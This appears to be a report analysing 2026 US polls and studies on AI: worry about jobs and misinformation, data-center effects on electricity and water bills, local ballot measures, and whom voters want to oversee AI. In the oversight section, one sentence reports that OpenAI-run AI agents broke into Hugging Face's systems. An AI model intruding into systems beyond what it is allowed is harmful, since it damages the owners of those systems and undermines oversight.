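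Blue Rose found that 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within the next year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason. This is odd, because losing a job to AI cannot be more likely than losing a job for any reason. People may worry more about a danger when a question includes a cause, or they may think a job lost to AI would be harder to replace. Either way, the 56% is not an estimate of how many people expect AI to take their job or a family member's.

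ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises the Blue Rose survey for leading questions and false choices, and calls it a campaign tool. In one item, for example, 79% were concerned about "the government not having a plan" to protect workers, wording that suggests it has none. The slides end by comparing how much different videos raise support for Democrats. But ITIF accepts that the public's anxieties are real, and the survey's results on national job losses are close to those of pollsters without a campaign purpose.

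In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 said that an employer had replaced them or someone they know with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller, but the poll figure also includes people who only know someone who was replaced. If AI had replaced one worker in 200 and each respondent knew 60 randomly chosen workers, about 26% of respondents would know at least one person who had been replaced (1 − 0.995⁶⁰). Many people could therefore truthfully give this answer even if such losses were rare, though respondents can't always tell whether AI was the real reason.

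### What AI has done to employment so far

Most studies up to late 2026 find that AI has not caused large job losses across the US economy. They differ on how much it has hurt young workers and how much of the damage has other causes.

Many of these studies sort occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far AI can perform or assist with their tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, compared with about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

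Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The researchers summarise this as a 19% shortfall, since an index of 89 is 19% below one of 110. About half of that shortfall reflects growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% figure overstates the jobs lost. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and the gap for young workers came mainly from less hiring rather than more departures.

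Other evidence also points to slow hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. That estimate assumes the old trend would have continued. Measured white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic-era hiring may also have contributed.

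Two analyses disagree about whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among young workers. Different measures of exposure or different ways of grouping occupations could explain the conflict. Kaymak attributes the rise to people taking longer to find new jobs rather than to faster job loss, which fits the payroll evidence.

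Findings on graduates also seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, and including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made no significant difference. The papers can both be right, because a loss concentrated in a few subjects would largely disappear in an average over all graduates, and a programmer who takes a job in a shop no longer counts as unemployed.

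The cause is harder to settle. SIEPR's review cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. They also acknowledge that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, that their estimates shrink when they account for education, and that the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They call their results descriptive, not causal. According to SIEPR, once the researchers add further controls, the declines become notable only from 2024, by which time AI was more capable and more widely used.

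The Dallas Fed calculated that even if AI caused the whole decline among young workers, it would have raised national unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that workers with less exposure to AI accounted for about half of the national decline in the job-finding rate since mid-2023. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI had affected employment.

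The evidence supports some of the public's worries more than others. In the Blue Rose survey, 79% were concerned that young people entering the workforce would find fewer opportunities because of AI, and this is where researchers have found the clearest signs of harm. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Gen Z, the youngest group, expected fewer jobs. Worry about being replaced within a year has less support so far, because most of the change has come through hiring. News coverage may add to this worry. SIEPR reports that economists and industry leaders doubt that AI caused some of the layoffs companies attribute to it, since a company may want to save money or shed staff it hired during the pandemic. The 70% who expect fewer jobs may still be right, because the studies cover only the past.

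### Misinformation

In the AP-NORC poll, 47% of adults were more concerned than excited about how AI will affect the way they get information, 11% were more excited than concerned, and 40% were neither. The share who were more concerned was 52% in 2024, so this worry, unlike worry about jobs, has not grown.

Expectations were also milder than the 59% in the Narrative Strategies poll might suggest. Thirty-five percent of adults thought AI would make it harder to correct false information before it spreads widely, 23% thought it would make this easier, and 41% expected no change. By contrast, 46% thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand, and 22% thought it would make it harder.

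People's reports of their own experience are mixed. In 2026, 37% found it easy to know whether information is true, about the same as the 36% in 2024, although AI tools had become much more common. But 30% found it easy to know whether information about the midterm elections is true, down from 38% for election information before the 2024 election. AI-made fakes might be part of the reason, but AP-NORC found that the share who find it easy to get facts about registering to vote also fell, from 71% to 63%, which forged videos of candidates would not explain. Voters may find it harder to get information about a midterm election than about a presidential one.

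In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56% of Americans were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from an AI-generated one, but 28% had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. The true share is probably higher, because the 28% leaves out people who never found out. The figure also includes harmless clips, such as a fake video of a dancing dog, so it is a poor measure of political deception.

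None of these questions measures whether AI-made content has changed anyone's beliefs or vote. To affect an election, a fake has to reach voters, convince some of them and change how they vote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fake reached 30% of voters, convinced a fifth of those, and changed the votes of one in 20 of the people it convinced. It would change three votes in every 1,000, which could decide only a very close race. A fake that appeared the day before an election might change more. Measuring the effect would take an experiment that shows a fake to a random half of the participants and compares both groups' beliefs some weeks later.

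Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt things that are true. In the AP-NORC poll, 29% said they would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it, compared with 60% for information based on data. AP-NORC gives no earlier figure for photographs and videos, so it is unclear whether AI has lowered trust in them.

In the same poll, 41% thought that the results of AI chat programs are rarely or never based on facts, fewer than thought so of campaign messages from the Democrats (47%) or the Republicans (53%). The share of adults with little or no confidence that AI's information is reliable fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026.

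### Whether these worries count against a particular company

Worry about jobs gives a voter little reason to prefer one AI company to another. The employer decides whether to replace a worker, and can usually choose between several AI systems that do similar work. The same system can also have opposite effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly used it to assist workers. Both kinds of use were measured from conversations with one product, Anthropic's Claude. A voter worried mainly about jobs could reasonably answer "none of these" because they hold every company responsible, or because they blame employers and the government instead.

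What companies say about jobs could still affect how voters judge them. In a Blue Rose survey of 2,716 people, 67% distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say AI will not cause widespread job losses. A company that predicts job losses may not do better. When Slingshot Strategies quoted to respondents an AI executive's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% reacted with fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI. Some voters may respect the honesty of such a warning, while others may ask why the company is still building the technology.

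Misinformation gives voters more reason to distinguish between companies. Each developer decides which images its product will refuse to make and whether to label the ones it does make. Chatbots also make factual errors, and a user who catches one knows whose product made it. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images could therefore damage xAI in particular. But someone who sees a fake video online usually can't tell which tool made it, so voters who worry about fakes in general are more likely to blame AI as a whole than any one company.

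The company that spreads a fake may also differ from the one whose tool made it. In the AP-NORC poll, 42% of adults got information about the government from social media at least once a day, but only 12% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what they found there. Voters who blame social networks for misinformation might reject Meta and X but still name a company such as Microsoft. co/efficient could test this by comparing the answers of voters who worried mainly about misinformation with those of voters who worried mainly about jobs. If this reasoning is right, the voters worried about jobs should choose "none of these" more often.

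## Worry about electricity bills and water

Voters in the August survey also worried about water and electricity costs. Both worries come from data centers, buildings full of computers that run AI systems, video streaming, card payments and other services. A data center can affect households that never use AI, because they share its power grid and often its water supply.

### How much electricity data centers use

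*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The researchers, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, started with shipments of servers and chips, estimated how much power each type draws, and added cooling and other overheads. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. The forecast depends most on how heavily the AI servers that answer users' requests are used and how much power they draw when idle. Higher values for both raise it to 782 TWh.

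These figures cover all data centers except those that mine cryptocurrency. In 2024, only 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in use had specialised AI chips, though each of these draws far more power than an ordinary server. AI servers could make up nearly 40% of the total by 2030.

Researchers agree more about how much electricity data centers use now than about how much they will use. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts their share of US electricity at about 4.5% in 2024 and cites a forecast of 9% to 17% for 2030. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency forecast only about 430 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to cause a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, while *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) gives a share of more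 than 40% over five years.

National shares also hide how concentrated data centers are. They use more than 20% of the electricity in Virginia, the state with the most.

### How a data center can raise a household's bill

Data centers can raise household bills most directly by raising the price of power. Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first, and in a wholesale market the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. A large data center runs day and night, so operators have to use more expensive plants more often. The higher price then applies to all the electricity sold, including what households were already using.

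Some grid operators also pay plant owners to guarantee their plants will be available when demand peaks. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, buys this guaranteed capacity at auction. It forecasts peak demand and accepts offers from the cheapest up until it has enough. If data centers raise the forecast, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and again every plant gets the higher price.

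A large data center may also need new lines, substations and power plants. Utilities recover this spending over many years, usually with a return for their investors. State and federal regulators decide how to divide the cost. They can charge it directly to the data center, or divide it among all customer groups according to how much electricity each group uses in total or at the busiest hours.

An example with invented numbers shows how these costs combine. A utility's only customers are 100,000 homes, each using 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. The utility pays 5 cents per kWh for power, including guaranteed capacity, and $80 million a year for lines and other fixed costs. Its total cost is $130 million a year, or $1,300 per home. A company now plans a data center that would use 250 million kWh a year, a quarter as much as all the homes together.

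| Case | Sales (million kWh) | Power price (cents per kWh) | Fixed costs | Total cost | Yearly bill per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 1,000 | 5 | $80m | $130m | $1,300 |
| Grid has room to spare | 1,250 | 5 | $85m | $147.5m | $1,180 |
| Grid is short, everyone pays the same rate | 1,250 | 6 | $110m | $185m | $1,480 |
| Grid is short, data center pays for all new equipment | 1,250 | 6 | $110m | $185m | $1,400 |
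| Utility builds, data center never opens | 1,000 | 5 | $110m | $160m | $1,600 |

If the grid has spare capacity, the data center lowers everyone's bill by $120 because it pays a fifth of the fixed costs and adds little to them. If the grid is short of power and lines, the same data center raises the bill by $180.

In the fourth case, the data center pays for its own power and the $30 million of new equipment, but nothing towards the old fixed costs. Each home still pays $100 more, because the price of each of its 10,000 kWh has gone up by a cent. If the data center also paid a fifth of the $80 million in old fixed costs, the bill would drop to $1,240, lower than before the data center opened. Whether a company "pays its own way" therefore depends on which costs people count.

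### When a large customer lowers everyone's bill

In a simple case like this, where all customers pay the same rate, a new customer lowers the rate if each kWh it uses adds less to the utility's costs than the existing average, which was 13 cents in the example. The data center added $17.5 million for 250 million kWh, or 7 cents per kWh, when the utility had spare capacity, and 22 cents per kWh when there was a shortage.

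Watten and colleagues derive a similar condition and expect that almost every part of the country met it in the past. Fixed costs are a large share of a power system's costs, and new plants have tended to be cheaper per kWh than the existing mix. In the second half of the 20th century, US electricity demand rose while inflation-adjusted prices fell. But the result depends on utilities being able to build what they need. Waits for gas turbines, shortages of transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal permits for wind and solar now make that harder.

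Customers may not benefit even when average costs fall. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures when they ask regulators to approve rates. In the paper's example, a utility with spare capacity could divide its new costs of $147.5 million by its old sales of 1,000 million kWh and charge 14.75 cents per kWh, instead of the 11.8 cents it would charge using updated sales. Homes would pay more even though serving them had become cheaper.

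### What researchers have measured

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from the grid operator PJM. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centers accounted for 9% of the wholesale price of power in 2026 up to July, or about 1 cent per kWh (Utility Dive, 2026). This figure covers only the cost of guaranteed capacity, so any effect on the price of the electricity itself or the cost of transmission lines would be additional.

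The monitor held data centers responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from PJM's July 2026 auction and 46% of the charges from its last four main auctions, according to Utility Dive. Much of this demand does not exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers was for ones not yet built, Utility Dive reports. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

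High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, found that obstacles outside the market prevent new supply from arriving fast enough. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, largely because of data centers.

National studies disagree about whether data centers have raised household electricity rates. Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, estimate that the growth of data centers from 2019 to 2024 lowered residential rates by 6% on average. Simply comparing states would be misleading, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore used the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan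 to predict where data centers would go. Data centers need fibre-optic cables, which often follow those highways, but the plan should have little other connection with recent electricity prices once population and economic output are taken into account.

That figure is uncertain. The researchers' estimate for 2019 to 2024 is only half as strong, implying a fall of about 3%, and another of their methods found no effect. When they used the 1947 plan, they could not control for every lasting difference between states, because the plan never changes. A state with many miles of highway may have cheaper power for reasons that population and output don't account for.

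Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, reached the opposite conclusion by linking data centers' arrival between 2010 and 2024 to individual utilities' prices. Residential rates rose by 2.1%, and the effect on average rates was larger among investor-owned utilities and in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition. Price effects were smaller where utilities made better use of their equipment, which fits the argument about shared fixed costs. In the Athens Independent article *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, another group of researchers estimated a 5% effect on local electricity prices. They were less certain of this effect than of their other results, partly because a utility's territory usually covers several counties.

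The different units may explain part of the conflict, since an increase in one utility's area could disappear in a state average. The dates also matter, because both national studies stop in 2024, before most of the recent rise in PJM's capacity costs. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, also describes PJM as an exception in a Berkeley Lab study.

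The next table applies the results to a hypothetical household that uses 1,000 kWh and pays $150 a month. It also includes a forecast for Texas from *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Period and place | Result | Effect on a $150 monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2019 to 2024, US states | 6% lower | −$9 |
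| Meeks and colleagues | 2010 to 2024, US utilities | 2.1% higher | +$3 |
| Athens Independent | Counties where data centers opened | 5% higher | +$7.50 |
| PJM's market monitor | 2026 to July, PJM region | 1.05 cents per kWh, capacity only | +$10.50 if passed on in full |
| Zhou and colleagues | Forecast for 2030, Texas | 1.64 cents per kWh, May to October | +$16.40 |

Zhou and colleagues modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data centers announced in Texas. About 68% of the increase in what households pay for electricity came from higher wholesale prices and 32% from charges for transmission lines. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents, while leaving the data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. Many of the announced projects may never open, so the forecast is closer to an upper limit than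 a prediction. However, a quarter of the announced demand produced about 60% of the wholesale part of the increase, 0.67 cents compared with 1.12 cents for all of it.

In another study, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that the grid equipment data centers needed cost $8.25 billion in 2025 on four major grids. By their estimate, data centers paid 38% of this and residents paid most of the rest (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study*, 2026). Lower-income and rural households paid a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026).

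Voters have also seen their bills rise for other reasons. Americans paid almost 10% more for electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to WRI, an environmental research organisation, which calls the causes complex and variable. In California, average prices rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs. If a household's bill rises in the year a data center opens nearby, the bill doesn't show how much of the increase the data center caused.

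### How data centers use water

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centers remove this heat by evaporating water. Others use air or sealed loops of liquid, which require little water but often need more electricity.

Figures for data center water use often mix up withdrawal and consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a data center takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) found in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* that a typical large data center consumes 74% of the water it withdraws. The average across all public water supplies in the contiguous United States is about 12%, since most household wastewater flows back to a river after treatment.

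Data centers also use water indirectly, through the electricity they buy. Gas, coal and nuclear plants need water for cooling, and water evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. According to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons (66 billion litres) on site in 2023 and about 210 billion gallons through their electricity. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) therefore considers power plants the larger problem. Other studies give estimates of indirect consumption as low as 2.4 times on-site consumption. The power plants may be far away, so a town with a new data center may notice only the water the building itself uses.

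The water consumed on site comes to a little more than a pint a day for each of 340 million Americans. Adding the water used to generate electricity brings the total to just under two gallons.

The effect on a single dry district can be much greater. Suppose a district has 25,000 people in 10,000 homes, and each home withdraws 300 gallons a day, for a total of 3 million gallons. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample of 65 large data centers around the world, the median facility withdraws 121,000 gallons a day, which would add only 4% to this hypothetical district's demand. The three largest users average 3.1 million gallons a day, so one of that size would double the demand. If that data center used up 74% of the water it withdrew, it would consume about 92 gallons a day for every resident.

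Averages also understate the strain in summer. A data center can use 3 to 30 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day, while the ratio for a hospital is usually below 3. At ten times its average, even the median data center would need 1.2 million gallons on a hot day, when residents and farmers also need the most water. A water utility has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough to meet that day's demand. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns of public concern that residents could pay a disproportionate share of such costs, so a data center could raise a household's water bill in much the same way as its electricity bill.

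Industry representatives say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study from Virginia. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, 91% used more than the average large office building. Both claims could be true, because that sample consists mainly of large facilities run by major technology companies, while the Virginia study may have included many smaller ones. The office figure used for comparison also dates from 2012.

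Newer data centers could use much less water on site. ITIF points to cooling systems that consume little or none, even with hotter chips. But one analysis that Cooley and Shimabuku cite found that two thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress.

### Polls on data centers

Gallup found that roughly 70% of Americans oppose having a data center near them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

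The similar percentages measure different opinions. A person can oppose a data center near home because of noise but want more built elsewhere in the country. Someone else may support a pause until the state writes rules and welcome construction afterwards. When Navigator Research asked about building in general in December 2025, voters split almost evenly between an argument for more data centers and one for slowing or stopping them. Opinion may have hardened since, but part of the difference probably comes from the word "near".

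More people may soon face this question where they live. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew analysis in which 87% of existing data centers were in urban areas, but more than two thirds of planned ones were in rural areas. The research described in Athens Independent found strong economic benefits in metropolitan counties and minimal gains in many rural ones. Rural opposition could therefore reflect a reasonable judgement that the benefits will go elsewhere.

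### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centers.

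*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial bans. In the industry's other 13 defeats, voters rejected proposals that would have helped or signalled support for a data center. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Several Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Some measures were advisory, so officials do not have to follow them.

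Trapnell lists voters' reasons as demand for water and electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. A ban in one town does little for that town's electricity bills if the same company builds 20 miles away on the same grid, but it keeps out the noise and protects the land and local water. Voters who wanted lower bills may have wanted to send a message, or may not have known how widely the grid spreads the costs.

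Data center opponents won almost everywhere they got a vote, in 40 of 41 places. That doesn't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way, because the 41 places aren't a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents have organised against a project or officials expect a dispute, and a town that welcomed its data center would have had little reason to vote on one.

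The votes add something to the polls because a town that bans a data center gives up possible tax revenue and construction jobs, a consequence that answering a survey doesn't have. They are weaker evidence of how important the issue was to voters, since someone already filling in a ballot did not have to rank data centers above other issues. In Ohio's US Senate race, Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign, called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. His win is consistent with the issue having become important to voters, but many other things affect a Senate race.

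The results are weak evidence of whether voters trust AI companies. Voters were not asked which company is responsible, and they could oppose a noisy building next to a school even if they admired Anthropic, or support a data center that would pay for the school even if they distrusted the whole industry. Residents may not know which AI company would use the building, because the owner is often a developer that rents space to others. The votes bear on trust more narrowly, because developers usually promise jobs, tax revenue and protection from higher bills, and voters who rejected a data center either did not believe those promises or did not think they were enough.

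Worry about electricity bills and water could have led voters in the August survey to choose "none of these" without judging how companies build AI. It could also have hurt some companies more than others. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run their own large data centers, so they are more likely to come up in a local dispute than a company that rents computing power.

### Pledges and public relations

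In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits them to paying the full cost of power for their data centers. It is not known how far they have kept it. Feng and You estimate that data centers paid 38% of grid costs, but that figure is for 2025, before the pledge. The $6.3 billion that PJM's monitor attributed to data centers in July does not prove that any company broke the pledge either, because the auction raises prices for all customers, whatever a company pays for its own supply.

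The pledge could also do less for households than they expect. Even if a company pays for every new line and substation, households can still face higher wholesale prices, as in the fourth case of the example. In Zhou and colleagues' model, most of the saving from local gas plants came from lower wholesale prices, so building new power plants close to the data centers would probably help more.

Some states and utilities have turned to contracts and rates that companies cannot easily get out of. AEP Ohio, a utility, makes data centers pay for at least 85% of the energy they sign up for, even if they use less. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts. Such rules mainly protect other customers when a data center opens late or uses less power than planned, but they do not reverse a rise in the market price. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission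 began to examine whether regional grids divide the cost of upgrades fairly.

The industry is also trying to change opinion. Broadband Breakfast's *PR Push Seen as Key to Overcoming Data Center Opposition* (2026) describes a talk in which Parker Slaybaugh, a public affairs executive, advised developers to poll residents before announcing a project, fit their message to the results, then offer benefits such as money for schools or fire stations, and stay involved after construction. Slaybaugh's example was Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the developer Vantage gave free car washes to residents whose cars were covered in construction dust. In April, voters there approved a referendum requiring their consent for certain large development incentives.

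## Whom voters want to oversee AI

Some towns could vote on a data center, but nobody votes on the release of a new AI model. Voters who don't trust the companies to judge their own models have reason to want the government to take charge only if they trust it more than the companies. A voter who considers both incompetent, or who thinks officials do what the companies ask, gains nothing by moving the decision to the government.

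How much trust the government needs also depends on its role. Deciding which models a company may release takes a good deal of expertise and honesty, while requiring the company to hire an outside tester takes less.

### Support for rules

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Most (73%) were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. Much of the demand for rules may therefore come from worry about criminals and hostile governments.

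Distrust of AI companies can't be the only reason for this support. In the same poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 24% had at least some. Since 86% wanted the standards, at least 10% of adults must have both wanted them and had some trust in the leaders (86 + 24 − 100).

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken on almost the same days. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers show which goals people share but not how they want to reach them, since one person may want a ban and another more money for safety research.

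A third September poll asked who should decide the future of AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties thought the American public should decide, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. The poll covered 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said AI was moving too fast. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores commissioned it. The AI industry had opposed Bores, a Democrat, in his failed run for Congress. Few people would choose billionaires over the public, and "the public" could act through Congress, a state legislature or a referendum, so the result is better evidence of hostility to the industry's leaders than of support for any particular overseer.

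All three polls followed a summer of bad news for the industry. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. These events may have increased support for rules after the August survey, but they did not create it, since 59% of registered voters had told Fox News in January that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

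The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents wanted slower development or thought AI was moving too fast. Quinnipiac got 77% when it asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives both a reason and an end point. A week earlier, CBS News and YouGov asked about the speed of development without mentioning safety and got 55%.

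### Doubts about the government

Voters have little confidence in either party on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 20% thought Republicans were better on the issue and 19% thought Democrats were (The Washington Times, 2026). Another 24% saw little difference between them, and 33% considered both inadequate. Only the 33% clearly said they trust neither party, although the newspaper's opening paragraph says a majority of voters do. The 24% who saw little difference may think both would do an acceptable job. In September's AP-NORC poll, which had a more direct question about trust, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

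Most registered voters also had little or no trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI, according to a December 2025 Morning Consult poll for the Tech Oversight Project. Only 15% had a great deal of trust, and 21% had a fair amount. When asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49% chose "Big Tech" and 7% chose ordinary consumers and families.

Naming the administration probably affected which voters expressed trust, but perhaps not how many. A month later, Fox News asked registered voters how confident they were in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. The question didn't name the president, and 36% had a great deal of confidence or some, the same total as for the administration. Confidence was still partisan, at 57% among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (Fox News, 2026).

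In a May poll for CBS News, two thirds of adults thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that people and companies use AI appropriately (CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026)).

Voters may give the government low ratings like these for opposite reasons. Some may think it would regulate AI badly and should stay out, while others may be angry that it has not regulated enough. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, is in the second group. She complained in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". She would presumably be among the 67% who disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, but she wants more government action.

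Most people seem to want the government to do more to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, whose party held the White House, 58% said it had done too little.

### Government or companies

Verasight tested the missing premise most directly. In June 2026, it asked adults who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and most of the others did not know enough to say. Of those who chose one or the other, about two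 thirds chose the government.

The answers also depend on whether the question presents the risk as already established. In the same survey, 80% supported letting the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk". That wording skips the hardest question, which is who decides whether a system poses a risk. When the government and the company disagree about that, only 49% would side with the government.

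Fox News has asked about oversight in three different ways. In December 2025 it asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that the technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The three government answers add up to 61%, so more voters chose some part of government than chose the industry. The industry came first because the questionnaire listed it as one answer and divided government into three. The August survey had the reverse problem, since it listed the companies separately and "none of these" as a single answer.

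In May 2026 Fox asked voters to rate each possible overseer separately. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% thought the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government, and 39% of state governments. Voters can give the industry responsibility without trusting it. For example, people expect a carmaker to make sure its brakes work partly so that they know whom to blame if the brakes fail.

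In a June Fox poll, voters chose "Big Tech" over "Big Government" as the greater threat to the country's future by 52% to 47%, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. With 1,002 respondents, the simple margin of error on that lead is about 6 points, so the two could be level. The change since 2019, when voters chose government by 58% to 35%, is much more certain, because a swing of 28 points is several times what chance could explain. But the question covers all of government and technology, so a voter could choose government because of taxes or policing and still want it to inspect AI models.

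Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on US competitiveness in technology, let people choose more than one overseer. Of those surveyed, 54% said the government should create rules for companies that develop AI, and 53% said companies should agree on shared rules (Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 16% would let each company write its own. For testing, 72% wanted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves.

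The table puts these results together with one from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the fuller account of the AIPI poll.

| Poll | What respondents decided | Government | Companies | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Who leads on safety standards | 62% | 24% | About 14% not sure |
| Balara, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | 61% across three bodies | 28% | About 10% no regulation |
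| Verasight, June 2026 | Final say in a safety dispute | 49% | 16% | 35% not sure |
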